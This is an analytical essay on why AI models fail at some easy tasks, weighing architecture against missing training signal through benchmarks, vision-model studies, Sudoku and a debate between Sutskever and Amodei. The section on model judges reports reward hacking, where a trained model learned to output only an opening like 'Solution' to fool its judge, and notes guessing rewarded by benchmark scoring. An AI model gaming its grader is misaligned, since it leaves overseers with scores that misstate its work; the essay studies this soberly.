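- Reasoning training might teach general habits. This one moved him.

Sotala was at first about 70% confident that training models to write long chains of thought would not make much difference. Then he noticed that Claude could usually correct a mistake once someone pointed it out. He reasoned that a model trained to keep checking its writing for unrealistic claims and contradictions might catch most of the failures on his list, including ones it had not been trained on. He cut his confidence to 30% at most.

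A weakness of his argument is that no list of repaired examples could refute it. But it does predict that equally simple new failures will keep appearing. The car-wash question, which appeared about a year after his post, fits this well. Other readers added examples to the discussion. When asked to check that a coach's messages had at most ten sentences, Claude Opus 4 flagged messages with fewer than ten as breaking the rule. GPT-5 lost at noughts and crosses in the usual way when it answered at once. With a chain of thought, it blocked the first trap but fell into a second.

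### Sutskever and Amodei on reward training

People who build these systems disagree about this too. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, apologises, and brings back the first bug while fixing the second. He found this hard to reconcile with the models' scores on difficult tests.

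His main explanation is that developers choose the training signal with tests in mind. In pretraining they use all the text they can get, but for reinforcement learning they have to build environments, which are tasks with a way of scoring the result. He thinks they take inspiration from the tests they want the model to do well on. This would do little harm if models extended what they learned to other tasks, but if they do not, the gains are limited to the tests and tasks like them.

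Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career, and Sutskever says that today's models resemble the first, only more so. In Patel's view, developers could either build a larger and more varied set of training environments or look for a way for models to learn more from each one.

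Amodei defended the first course in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He cites pretraining as evidence. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at that did not make a model much better at other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide sample of the web and began to generalize. For example, it could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices it had never seen. Amodei expects reward training to go the same way as developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He says the environments are meant to get the model to generalize, and nobody needs to cover every skill. He adds that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't, but he gave no figures.

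The analogy is imperfect because the internet supplied GPT-2's broad data almost free, whereas somebody has to build each environment and its scoring. Breadth may therefore come much more slowly this time, even if Amodei is right about its effect. Patel raised a related objection with him, attributed to Richard Sutton, that a system with a human-like ability to learn would not need specially built environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser.

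Amodei and Sutskever, who run companies that depend on their being right, disagree about why models need far more data than people do. Amodei thinks the gap may matter little, because people start with a brain that evolution has shaped and a model starts from random weights, so pretraining has to do some of evolution's work. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He argues that if people still learn those skills quickly and reliably, they probably have a better way of learning. He believes machines could learn that way too, so he does not think the limit is permanent.

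### What the measurements of transfer show

Public experiments with reward training have mostly been narrow, and their results seem to fit Sutskever's account better. The mathematics training that Wen and colleagues studied carried over to new competition problems but not to a test with many physics questions. In Chen and colleagues' study, progress on some easy problems spread to other easy problems, but progress on the parts of a hard problem did not spread to the whole.

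Amodei could accept all of this, because training on mathematics alone is like training GPT-1 on fiction. A result that supports him would have to come from broad training, which only the large laboratories do, and they don't publish the details. One sign in his favour, raised in the replies to Sotala, is that DeepSeek R1 led a ranking of creative writing at the time. R1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with rewards that had little to do with fiction. But another AI model judged the writing, and a second commenter found R1 fixated on minor details and hard to steer.

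The trap questions give a better view of recent releases. The share of traps avoided rose from 41.2% with GPT-5.4 to 45.5% with GPT-5.5, and from 44.5% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 54.8% with Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 improved by 16 points on requests where a tool lacks a property the task needs, but by only 1 point on requests that violate the order of events or the limits of the human body. Claude Opus 4.7 improved by 3 points on the first kind and 14 on the second. A general gain in common sense should have raised all the categories more evenly. The figures also don't show whether the gains came from reward training or from something else the companies changed.

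The best evidence for Amodei's view is GPT-6 Astra's leap on ARC-AGI-3, because the games in that test are meant to be unfamiliar. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, however, Sutskever would compare it to his first student, who practises one kind of problem heavily. The published measurements fit Sutskever's description of the models of 2025 and early 2026 better than Amodei's. But Amodei's forecast is about what happens once the training is broad enough, and no public experiment has yet varied the breadth of reward training and measured the effect on tasks left out of it.

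## Are models weakest where answers are hardest to check?

Amodei and Sutskever disagree about whether training a model on tasks that a program can check also improves it on tasks that a program can't check. If the improvement mostly doesn't carry over, models should be best at mathematics and code and worst at work such as writing or giving advice. That pattern would support the missing-signal explanation, because there is no obvious reason why a limit of the transformer would mainly affect tasks that a program can't check.

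### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. There are 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of both. The 66 appear in both of the larger counts, so they have to come off twice, which leaves 401. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such a question like this:

1. The developers store the question together with its answer, 401.
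2. The model writes several attempts, say eight. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program takes the final number from each attempt and compares it with 401. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The program ignores the reasoning.
4. Suppose three attempts end in 401, four in 467 (the 66 came off only once) and one in 533 (they never came off). The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. Each correct attempt beat the average by 0.625, and each wrong one fell short by 0.375.
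5. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the correct attempts become a little more probable and those in the wrong attempts a little less.
6. The model moves on to thousands of other problems and may come back to this one later.

Subtracting 66 twice becomes more probable, without anyone telling the model to do it, because that step appears in the attempts that earn a reward and is missing from the others. The rest of a rewarded attempt becomes more probable too, including any pointless remarks or bad reasoning, which is how Chen and colleagues' small models came to be rewarded for faulty solutions. Over many problems, models pick up general habits. In a December 2025 review quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy says they learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until something works.

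If the request is for a funny wedding toast, step 3 has nothing to compare the attempts with.

### Karpathy's conditions and Wei's law

Karpathy's *Verifiability* gives three conditions that a task must meet for a model to practise it. The environment has to be resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one). The counting problem meets all three. Hiring a good manager meets none of them, since a company can't rerun the same year with a different candidate, each attempt takes months, and no automatic process can score the choice. Skills that a model can't practise have to come from imitating people or from generalization, which Karpathy says one can only hope for. He expects models to improve quickly at mathematics, code and puzzles, and to lag at creative work, strategy and common sense.

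In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei distinguishes solving a task from checking it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and seconds to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Some answers are harder to check than to produce. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

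His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable to the extent that it has five properties:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- many solutions can be checked at once
- the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely
- solutions can be ranked by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing

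Wei reasons that a network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. People can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key or tests for a program.

His evidence is that nearly all the popular benchmarks of the past decade had the first four properties, and AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers mostly measure what is easy to measure, so a list of solved benchmarks will mostly contain checkable tasks whether or not the law is true. To test the law, we also need to see how models do on work that is hard to check, and to look for checkable tasks where they still do badly.

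The grid below sorts some late-2026 evidence in this way. "Do well" means that models solve most of the task or match capable people.

| | Models do well | Models do badly |
|---|---|---|
| **A program can check the answer** | FrontierMath Tier 4 (97.6%) | Car-wash questions; reading images; open Erdős problems (3%) |
| **No program can check the answer** | Correctness of written proofs (up to 9 of 10); fluent prose | Exposition and citation in the same proofs |

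The thesis predicts the top left and bottom right cells. The other two are awkward for it.

### FrontierMath, from about 5% to 97.6%

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath in November 2024 because few mathematics tests were still hard for models. It added Tier 4 in July 2025. According to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), mathematics professors and postdocs wrote most of the Tier 4 problems. It says each of them spent a few weeks on a piece of research, then condensed it into a question whose answer a program can check. Epoch warned that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

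Sina put the best score on this FrontierMath tier at launch at about 5%. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3%, which would be three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems in the current set. It also solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

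The first and last figures are not directly comparable. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, it released a corrected version of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. The old scores may have been too low, because a model that solved a faulty problem correctly might have been marked wrong.

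The corrections can't explain most of the rise, though. Epoch left 31 Tier 4 problems unchanged, and at least 29 of those are private. Astra missed only one private problem, so it solved at least 28 of the unchanged ones. The best model at launch had solved about three problems in all.

Another worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see with those it couldn't. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 visible problems and 55% of the 20 hidden ones. With so few problems the gap could be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if access explained the score. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the visible problems and 42% of the hidden ones, which could also be chance. Epoch did not make this comparison for Astra.

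A checkable answer also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but Astra's solution was close to his own.

### The same proofs, graded for correctness and for writing

First Proof, a nonprofit that tests AI on research mathematics, has reviewers grade several qualities of the same text. Their grades test the thesis better than a comparison of mathematics with, say, poetry, because those two subjects differ in much more than how easy they are to check.

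In October 2026, First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems whose human solutions were at most 12 pages long. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the anonymised solutions for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. GPT-6 Astra got seven of the ten right, but the experts judged the citations adequate in only four. ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra as its base model, got nine right and had adequate citations in seven. About a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

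The thesis predicts this pattern, and the comparison keeps the subject, model and difficulty the same. Poor exposition is stronger evidence for the thesis than poor citation, because a program can partly check whether a cited paper exists and contains the theorem. Poor citation may therefore be due to developers giving it little attention. First Proof's summary also gives no marks for the human solutions, so we can't tell how much worse the AI proofs are to read than mathematicians' proofs.

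OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, allows a rougher comparison because it lists the model's scores beside those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works by typing commands into a computer and tests check the outcome, the score rose from 37.3% to 57.9%. On HealthBench Professional, where another AI model grades answers to health questions, it rose from 60.5% to 63.4%. But the gain was also small on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, where the score rose from 72.7% to 74.1%, even though code is the standard example of checkable work.

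### Checkable tasks where models still do badly

Formal proof may be the purest checkable task, because in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a program verifies every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem to prove or disprove each one in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

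This is weaker evidence against Wei's law than it seems. Wei's claim covers only tasks that are possible to solve, and no person had solved these problems either. The Erdős problems also lack his fifth property, since Lean only accepts or rejects a proof and gives no credit for a near miss. Wei's example of a task with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. Any reduction in the outer hexagon's size is a measurable improvement, and Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates and tests many candidate solutions, made progress on the problem.

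Weaknesses on tasks that people find easy fit the thesis less well. The car-wash question and its variants have one-word answers that a program could check instantly, yet many models still failed them months after the question became famous. Karpathy discussed this case at an investors' event in 2026 and said, in the transcript he posted, that skill depends on whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care" (Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). Labs have little commercial reason to train models to give advice about driving 50 metres. He gives chess as an example of a skill that a lab did care about. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5, which he attributes to the large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to the pretraining text.

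This refinement is plausible, but it makes the thesis harder to test. Willison quotes Karpathy from April 2026 saying that coding improved so much because tests give it a clear reward and because business customers value it. Since code has both advantages, its success can't show which one matters more. The summary of the 2026 talk, which Karpathy had an AI model write, multiplies verifiability, training attention, data coverage and economic value. Almost any weakness can be blamed on a low value for one of these four factors if nobody measured them beforehand. A laboratory could use the formula to make a prediction by recording how many training environments it had built for each skill before testing the skills.

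Performance also changes while checkability stays the same. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that, about five years ago, OpenAI's researchers celebrated when a model scored 55% on grade-school word problems, on which children aged nine to 12 scored 60%. Those answers were as easy to check then as they are now. Scores improved when developers had larger models, chains of thought and a way to use the checks in training. Performance on ARC-AGI-3 went through a similar change in six months. A checker makes it possible to train on a weakness, but developers still have to do the training, and it has to work.

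Models sometimes fail even when answers are easy to check. Small models failed the problems that Chen and colleagues called unlearnable, despite exact answers and direct training. Reading images could be another important case, since the answers are easy to check and the skill is commercially valuable.

A high score on a checkable task can also depend on the model's familiarity with the problems. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, which is easy to check by running it. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% with its production safeguards off. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have already seen the flaws, so it built a second version from flaws found between June and August 2026. On that version Astra scored 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, but a program could check the attacks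 in both versions, so checkability can't explain the difference.

### Strong results without an automatic checker

The correctness of a proof in ordinary mathematical prose belongs in this cell, which is why First Proof needed 30 experts. Nine correct proofs out of ten is a strong result on research problems. The skill may have come from similar tasks that a program can check. OpenAI's mathematical systems rely on reinforcement learning to produce proofs in Lean, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI claims solution to “Millennium Prize Math Problem” in just 88 hours*. A model that has learned to write formal proofs has probably learned much of what it needs for informal ones. This would be the kind of transfer that Amodei says Anthropic sees, but between two very similar tasks.

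Mistakes still seem more likely to get through where there is no formal check. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had tried about 4,000 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI had since withdrawn three of them, all from the group without Lean proofs. Three is a small number, and errors in a formal proof would be harder to find because a program has already ruled out most kinds.

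Fluent prose is a clearer counterexample. In 2021, models could write smooth paragraphs but still failed at children's arithmetic, even though a program could check the arithmetic and not the paragraphs. Wei's law can accommodate this, because pretraining text always supplies the right answer, which is the word the author actually wrote next. But this only teaches the model what people tend to write, and Karpathy classes imitation among the weaker ways to learn. Imitation can give a model ordinary competence at writing without teaching it which of two competent paragraphs is better.

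So the thesis should be narrower. Models can become good at work that can't be checked when there is plenty of human work to imitate or a similar task that can be checked. Without either, developers have to create a training signal themselves.

### Making a signal with rubrics and model judges

Karpathy said in the 2026 talk that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, and that even for writing, a council of language model judges could produce something reasonable. The simplest form of model judging asks one model to rate another's answer, for example from 1 to 10. A more careful version uses a rubric, a list of specific criteria for one question. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might be that the answer says when to call an ambulance and asks about other symptoms. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. This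 follows Wei's advice to prepare the check in advance, but for questions without a single right answer.

Rubrics seem to work better than overall ratings as a training signal. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a strong model to write criteria for medical and scientific questions, then trained a smaller model on the resulting scores. The smaller model did better on a health benchmark than one trained on a judge's overall rating. But a model also grades that benchmark with a rubric, so the result shows that the training improved what such judges measure and is weaker evidence that a doctor would prefer the answers.

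Training against a judge is riskier than using one to score a finished model. If a judge makes random mistakes on 10% of answers, good answers still score higher on average, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. But if the judge consistently overrates a trick that the model uses in one attempt out of a thousand, training makes the trick more probable each time the model uses it, until it may appear in most answers. Averaging over more attempts doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistake every time. This is why Wei's fourth property, a check that tracks real quality closely, matters most.

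*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme example. The researchers trained a model using a second language model to judge whether its answers agreed with a reference answer. The first model ended up producing little more than an opening such as "Solution", which the judge marked as correct. Other judges, including well-known commercial models, accepted similar empty openings or even a single punctuation mark. When the researchers trained a judge on such empty answers, labelled as wrong, it almost stopped accepting them. But they could do this only because they had noticed the failure, and a judge's slight preference for flattering or long-winded answers is harder to notice.

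OpenAI already guards against one such preference by adjusting its HealthBench Professional scores for length, presumably because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion.

Karpathy finds that models write bloated, awkward code that works, and that they could not simplify a small program as far as he wanted. He suspects that their training doesn't reward elegance, or doesn't reward it well enough, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to adding such a reward. This is one programmer's experience, but if he is right, code should become cleaner once labs train models with a reliable measure of clean code. If training with several good measures doesn't help, an architectural limit becomes more plausible.

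### When the reward favours a guess

When models invent facts, a training signal exists but can reward the wrong behavior. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is 20% sure gains by guessing. FrontierMath scores answers this way. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only for a model that was more than 75% sure, and First Proof introduced negative marks in October 2026 for this reason. Kalai and colleagues accept that a model fresh from pretraining will make errors about arbitrary facts that it saw only once, such as a stranger's birthday. But this limit, like the proofs of unavoidable error that Mohsin and colleagues cite, doesn't apply to a system that can decline to answer. OpenAI's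 figures are consistent with the view that training can prevent at least some invention. On its internal test, the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra, although OpenAI hasn't said how much of the fall came from changing what it rewards.

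## Why do models misread images when the right answer is easy to check?

In 2026 leading models still misread clocks, lose track of crossing lines and miscount blocks. If checkable tasks improve fastest, clock reading should have been easy to fix, because a program can draw a million practice clocks and label each with the correct time. Researchers can examine the internals of open models to look for where the right answer is lost, so these failures are useful evidence on whether the cause is the architecture or missing training signal.

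### How a language model reads a picture

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. In a popular design, which *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes, developers take a language model that has already learned from text, attach an image encoder, and join the two with a small translation network, often called a projector. They then train the combination, usually on questions about pictures. The finished model works in four steps:

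1. Software resizes the picture and cuts it into square patches. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels, in patches of 14 by 14, gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches.
2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector. The encoder is usually a transformer too, so each vector also carries some information about the rest of the picture.
3. The projector converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for tokens of text.
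4. The language model reads the converted vectors together with the question and writes an answer.

Each step can lose information. If software reduces a picture from 1,155 pixels across to 336, a two-pixel gap between two circles shrinks to just over half a pixel. The encoder may discard detail that its training never required. It also finishes before the language model processes the question, so it can't extract more detail from the relevant part of the image. The projector may lose detail that the encoder kept. The language model may also receive the necessary information and fail to use it.

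### The record on three easy tests

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models on seven tasks, such as saying whether two circles overlap or which letter of a word has a red ring around it. The models averaged 58%, compared with 24% for guessing, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%. The researchers expected people to score 100% but did not measure it. All four models could usually count five interlocking circles, the number in the Olympic logo. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a set of more than five, it answered "5" 99.7% of the time. A later model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 73%, and its chain-of-thought version scored 72%.

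ClockBench, which followed in September 2025, asks models to read clock faces and then do calculations such as adding an hour or converting to another time zone. On the leaderboard of ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, people score 90.7%, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 39.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 28.9%. According to The Decoder, models that read the time correctly almost always got the follow-up calculation right, so the difficulty was in reading the clock. GPT-5 scored 32.8% in its chat version but only 11.1% when set to reason at length.

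Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, reported from Stanford University's annual AI Index that the best score by April 2026 was 50.6%, from GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting, compared with 90.1% for people. Scores rose from 11% to 51% within one series of models at the same setting. The human figure differs slightly between the two reports, so the test may have changed a little.

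The third test, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026), covers skills that children acquire before or alongside language. Its 388 questions involve matching shapes, following lines, imagining objects in three dimensions and spotting patterns. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. Children took a 20-question version. Most models did worse on it than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. All the children came from one school, so the comparison by age is rough.

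Scores for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 on these three tests do not seem to be public, and no model with a published score comes close to solving any of them. The nearest evidence for late 2026 comes from Chartography, a test of specialised professional charts whose results appear on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, Astra 71% and Opus 5.5 66.3%. Chartography also requires professional knowledge and several steps of reasoning, so a wrong answer is not necessarily a misreading.

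### What the encoder holds and what the model answers

Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared what an encoder represents with the answers from a whole model built on it. They joined each of four encoders to the same language model and trained only the projector, so each encoder was identical on its own and inside the whole model.

In one task, a photograph has a marked point, and a second photograph of the same scene, taken from another angle or in different light, has four candidates for the matching point. The team first tested the encoder directly, without any training, by choosing the candidate whose vector was most similar to that of the marked point. They then asked the whole model the same question as multiple choice, once with the photographs and once with a blank picture. The table gives the results for DINOv2, the encoder that did best on five of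 the six tasks.

| Task | Encoder read directly | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two views of one scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match the same part on two similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which of two objects is nearer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match the style of a painting | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
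| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

On the three matching tasks, the whole model did no better than chance (25%). It tended to pick much the same answer letters for a blank picture as for a real one. The direct reading also scored higher than the whole model on every task with the other three encoders.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. They repeated the direct reading on the vectors inside the projector and the language model, and it worked nearly as well almost all the way through, with some sharp falls in the last layer. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports a slightly different pattern for outlining objects, with the information growing over the first two-thirds of the layers and then dropping steeply. In both studies, the information got deep into the language model. Fu and colleagues also adjusted the prompt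 automatically, using 1,000 examples of each task, but this helped only a little. Finally, they trained each component separately, and on most tasks training the language model helped more than training the encoder or the projector.

The main experiment is weaker evidence about architecture because its language model had learned only from text, and the team kept that model's weights fixed while training the projector. A network with no practice at using image vectors would be expected to use them badly. But three ordinary open models whose developers had trained the encoder together with the rest of the model showed the same kind of drop, so the frozen weights can't fully explain it. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and nobody outside OpenAI can run the same comparison on Astra.

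Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found a similar gap using probes, small programs trained to read a network's internal numbers. In two small models, a probe on the encoder's output correctly counted how many times two lines crossed in at least 99% of cases. The models themselves scored 33% and 38%, where guessing would score 33%. But the probe was trained on 4,410 labelled pictures of crossing lines and the models on none, so this comparison favours the encoder. The matching tasks in Fu and colleagues' study avoid that problem.

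### If the information is present but unused

These results mostly rule out the encoder and the projector as the source of the errors on the tasks tested. The transformer could still have a limit somewhere between the image vectors and the answer. To test for one, researchers can help the same language model use the vectors and see whether it succeeds.

Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that models' deeper layers picked out the relevant part of an image even when the answer was wrong. When they masked the image to highlight that part, accuracy rose in four families of models without any further training.

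Models also struggle with pictures containing hidden text or objects, which people find by squinting or stepping back. *SemVink* (2025) reports that eleven models scored close to zero on these pictures, but over 99% after the researchers shrank them to between 32 and 128 pixels. At high resolution, hundreds of nearly identical background tokens seem to obscure the hidden shape. The models could recognise the content, but nothing had led them to zoom out first. A harness could shrink the pictures for them.

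There is also direct evidence that a language model can process visual information itself. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the encoder's output by limiting how much information image patches could share, and the language model largely made up for the loss. Together, these findings favour missing training signal over an architectural limit, at least for recognising and matching things.

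### Training on shapes, clocks and puzzles

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) tests the idea that the language model goes wrong by turning whatever it sees into a word and then reasoning about the word. Models matched things that have names much better than things that don't, although probes found enough information in both cases. Teaching a model invented names for unfamiliar shapes closed most of the gap. Training the model directly on the matching task worked better still and made its features less tied to names. It had apparently learned to compare the shapes themselves, which a fixed limit in the architecture would have prevented.

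The evidence that training gains transfer is less encouraging for clock reading. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh found that models read clock hands correctly less than a quarter of the time, and did worse with Roman numerals or stylised hands. IEEE Spectrum reports that models improved after extra training on clock pictures, then got worse again on a completely new collection. Photographs may make better training material than drawings. Training that drew on real scenes raised the accuracy of an open Llama model with 11 billion weights from about 1% to 46% on photographs of clocks. This required no new design, but the model was still wrong more than half the time.

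Chen, Xie and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on puzzles like BabyVision's. They collected 1,400 new training questions from a wider range of images and rewarded an open eight-billion-weight Qwen model for correct answers. Its score rose on both the training questions and similar questions held back from training. On BabyVision itself, its score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%.

| Type of question | Before | After |
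|---|---|---|
| Matching fine detail | 12.7% | 19.4% |
| Imagining objects in space | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| Finding patterns | 15.0% | 20.9% |
| Following lines and paths | 10.8% | 9.6% |

Models' failure to improve at following lines is this section's best evidence for an architectural limit. Chen, Xie and colleagues attribute it to a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model to write longer and better-organised reasoning, but a winding line is hard to put into words. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro described its route through a tangle of lines, switched to the wrong line at a crossing and matched the rubbish to the wrong bins. They conclude that progress may require designs that keep visual information intact while the model reasons.

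That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the training set had only 1,400 questions and even fewer were about lines. On one kind of line-following question, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83% correctly, GPT-5.2 56%, and several other models none. Google doesn't publish the details of Gemini's design, but such different scores are hard to explain by a limit that all transformers share. The transformer design also doesn't force a model to rely on its own description of an image, because the image vectors stay in the context and the model can attend to them again on each pass.

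The critic is right that a chain of thought is made of text, so the model can't sketch a half-finished route and look at it again, as people do with a finger or a pencil. But drawing did not help the image generators that Chen, Xie and colleagues tested on a version of BabyVision where the answer is a mark on the picture. The best of them, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got none of the mazes right. Being able to draw is evidently not enough if the model doesn't understand where the line goes.

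### The encoder, the text or a lack of effort?

The encoder and its connection to the language model probably cause some misreadings. Models did better when Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues moved the shapes further apart, and shrinking the pictures with hidden content also helps, so resolution matters. But wherever researchers have looked inside a model and compared its stages, the larger loss came after those two parts.

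The second explanation is that text rarely describes visual detail. A caption may mention a clock on a station wall, but it seldom gives the angle of the minute hand. The language model therefore learns what usually goes with clocks, or with interlocking rings, and answers from that. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly counted a table's rows and columns 60% of the time when the table was empty and 89% when each cell contained a word, as cells in documents usually do. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found the same pattern with classic optical illusions. When researchers altered the pictures so that the right answer changed, many models still gave the old one. One likely cause the paper lists is training that never requires the answer to change when the image does. This cause fits Fu and colleagues' results with blank pictures better than a faulty encoder does, and developers could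 correct it by training on pairs of images that differ in one visible detail.

Lack of effort is the hardest of the three to measure. Developers worked early on the kinds of images that businesses use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95% on questions about documents in 2024, but that year it also miscounted the rows and columns of empty tables. Businesses have little use for a model that reads wall clocks. In the April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 came last on ClockBench although it was among the strongest models elsewhere, which looks more like a difference in priorities than a limit of the transformer. The jump from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 also fits this explanation, if it came from training. However, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues published their list of failures in July 2024 and laboratories have had time to act on it, so neglect becomes a less convincing explanation each year that scores stay below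 those of a child.

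## What happens when only the architecture changes, or only the training?

OpenAI's models became much better at reading clocks between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, but outsiders couldn't tell which change caused the improvement. To find out what limits a model, researchers have to change one thing, keep everything else the same and measure again.

A full experiment needs four networks: the old and new designs, each trained in the old and new ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old design scores 20% after the old training and 60% after the new, while the new design scores 60% and 65%. A researcher who tried only the new design would blame the architecture, and one who tried only the new training would blame the training signal. Either change alone produces most of the improvement, so the weakness has no single cause.

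Keeping everything else the same is hard too. Two networks with the same number of weights can do very different amounts of computation if one runs its layers many times. A training recipe tuned for one design may work poorly for another. Released products differ in all these ways and in their harnesses. The cleanest comparisons come from small networks that a single team trains, and several of the best known use Sudoku.

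### The claim that transformers cannot do Sudoku

The chief executive of Pathway, which is developing an alternative to the transformer, argues in the TechRadar opinion article *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs* that reasoning under constraints is "precisely what the transformer architecture cannot do". The argument is that each word a model writes commits it to a direction, so it can't keep several possible solutions in play, and it can only abandon a dead end by writing out every step. On this view, a model that writes a Sudoku-solving program instead has handed the problem off without reasoning through it. As evidence, the article cites scores of 0% for three models from early 2025 (o3-mini-high, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1) on a set of hard puzzles called Sudoku-Extreme. The article promotes Pathway's own design but gives no Sudoku score for it.

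Sudoku-Extreme is much harder than the kind of Sudoku that the article says most of us can solve in a short train journey. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced the set in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* and also produced the 0% scores. They measured difficulty by how often a good solver program had to guess and then backtrack, which averaged 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for a collection of recent handmade puzzles.

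The limit on how much a model could write may also have mattered. Wang and colleagues list Claude 3.7 with a context of 8,000 tokens. That is about 360 tokens for each of 22 guesses, enough to write out the 81-cell grid about four times. This could explain Claude's score without any limit of the architecture, though not necessarily the other two scores.

### A small transformer that runs in a loop

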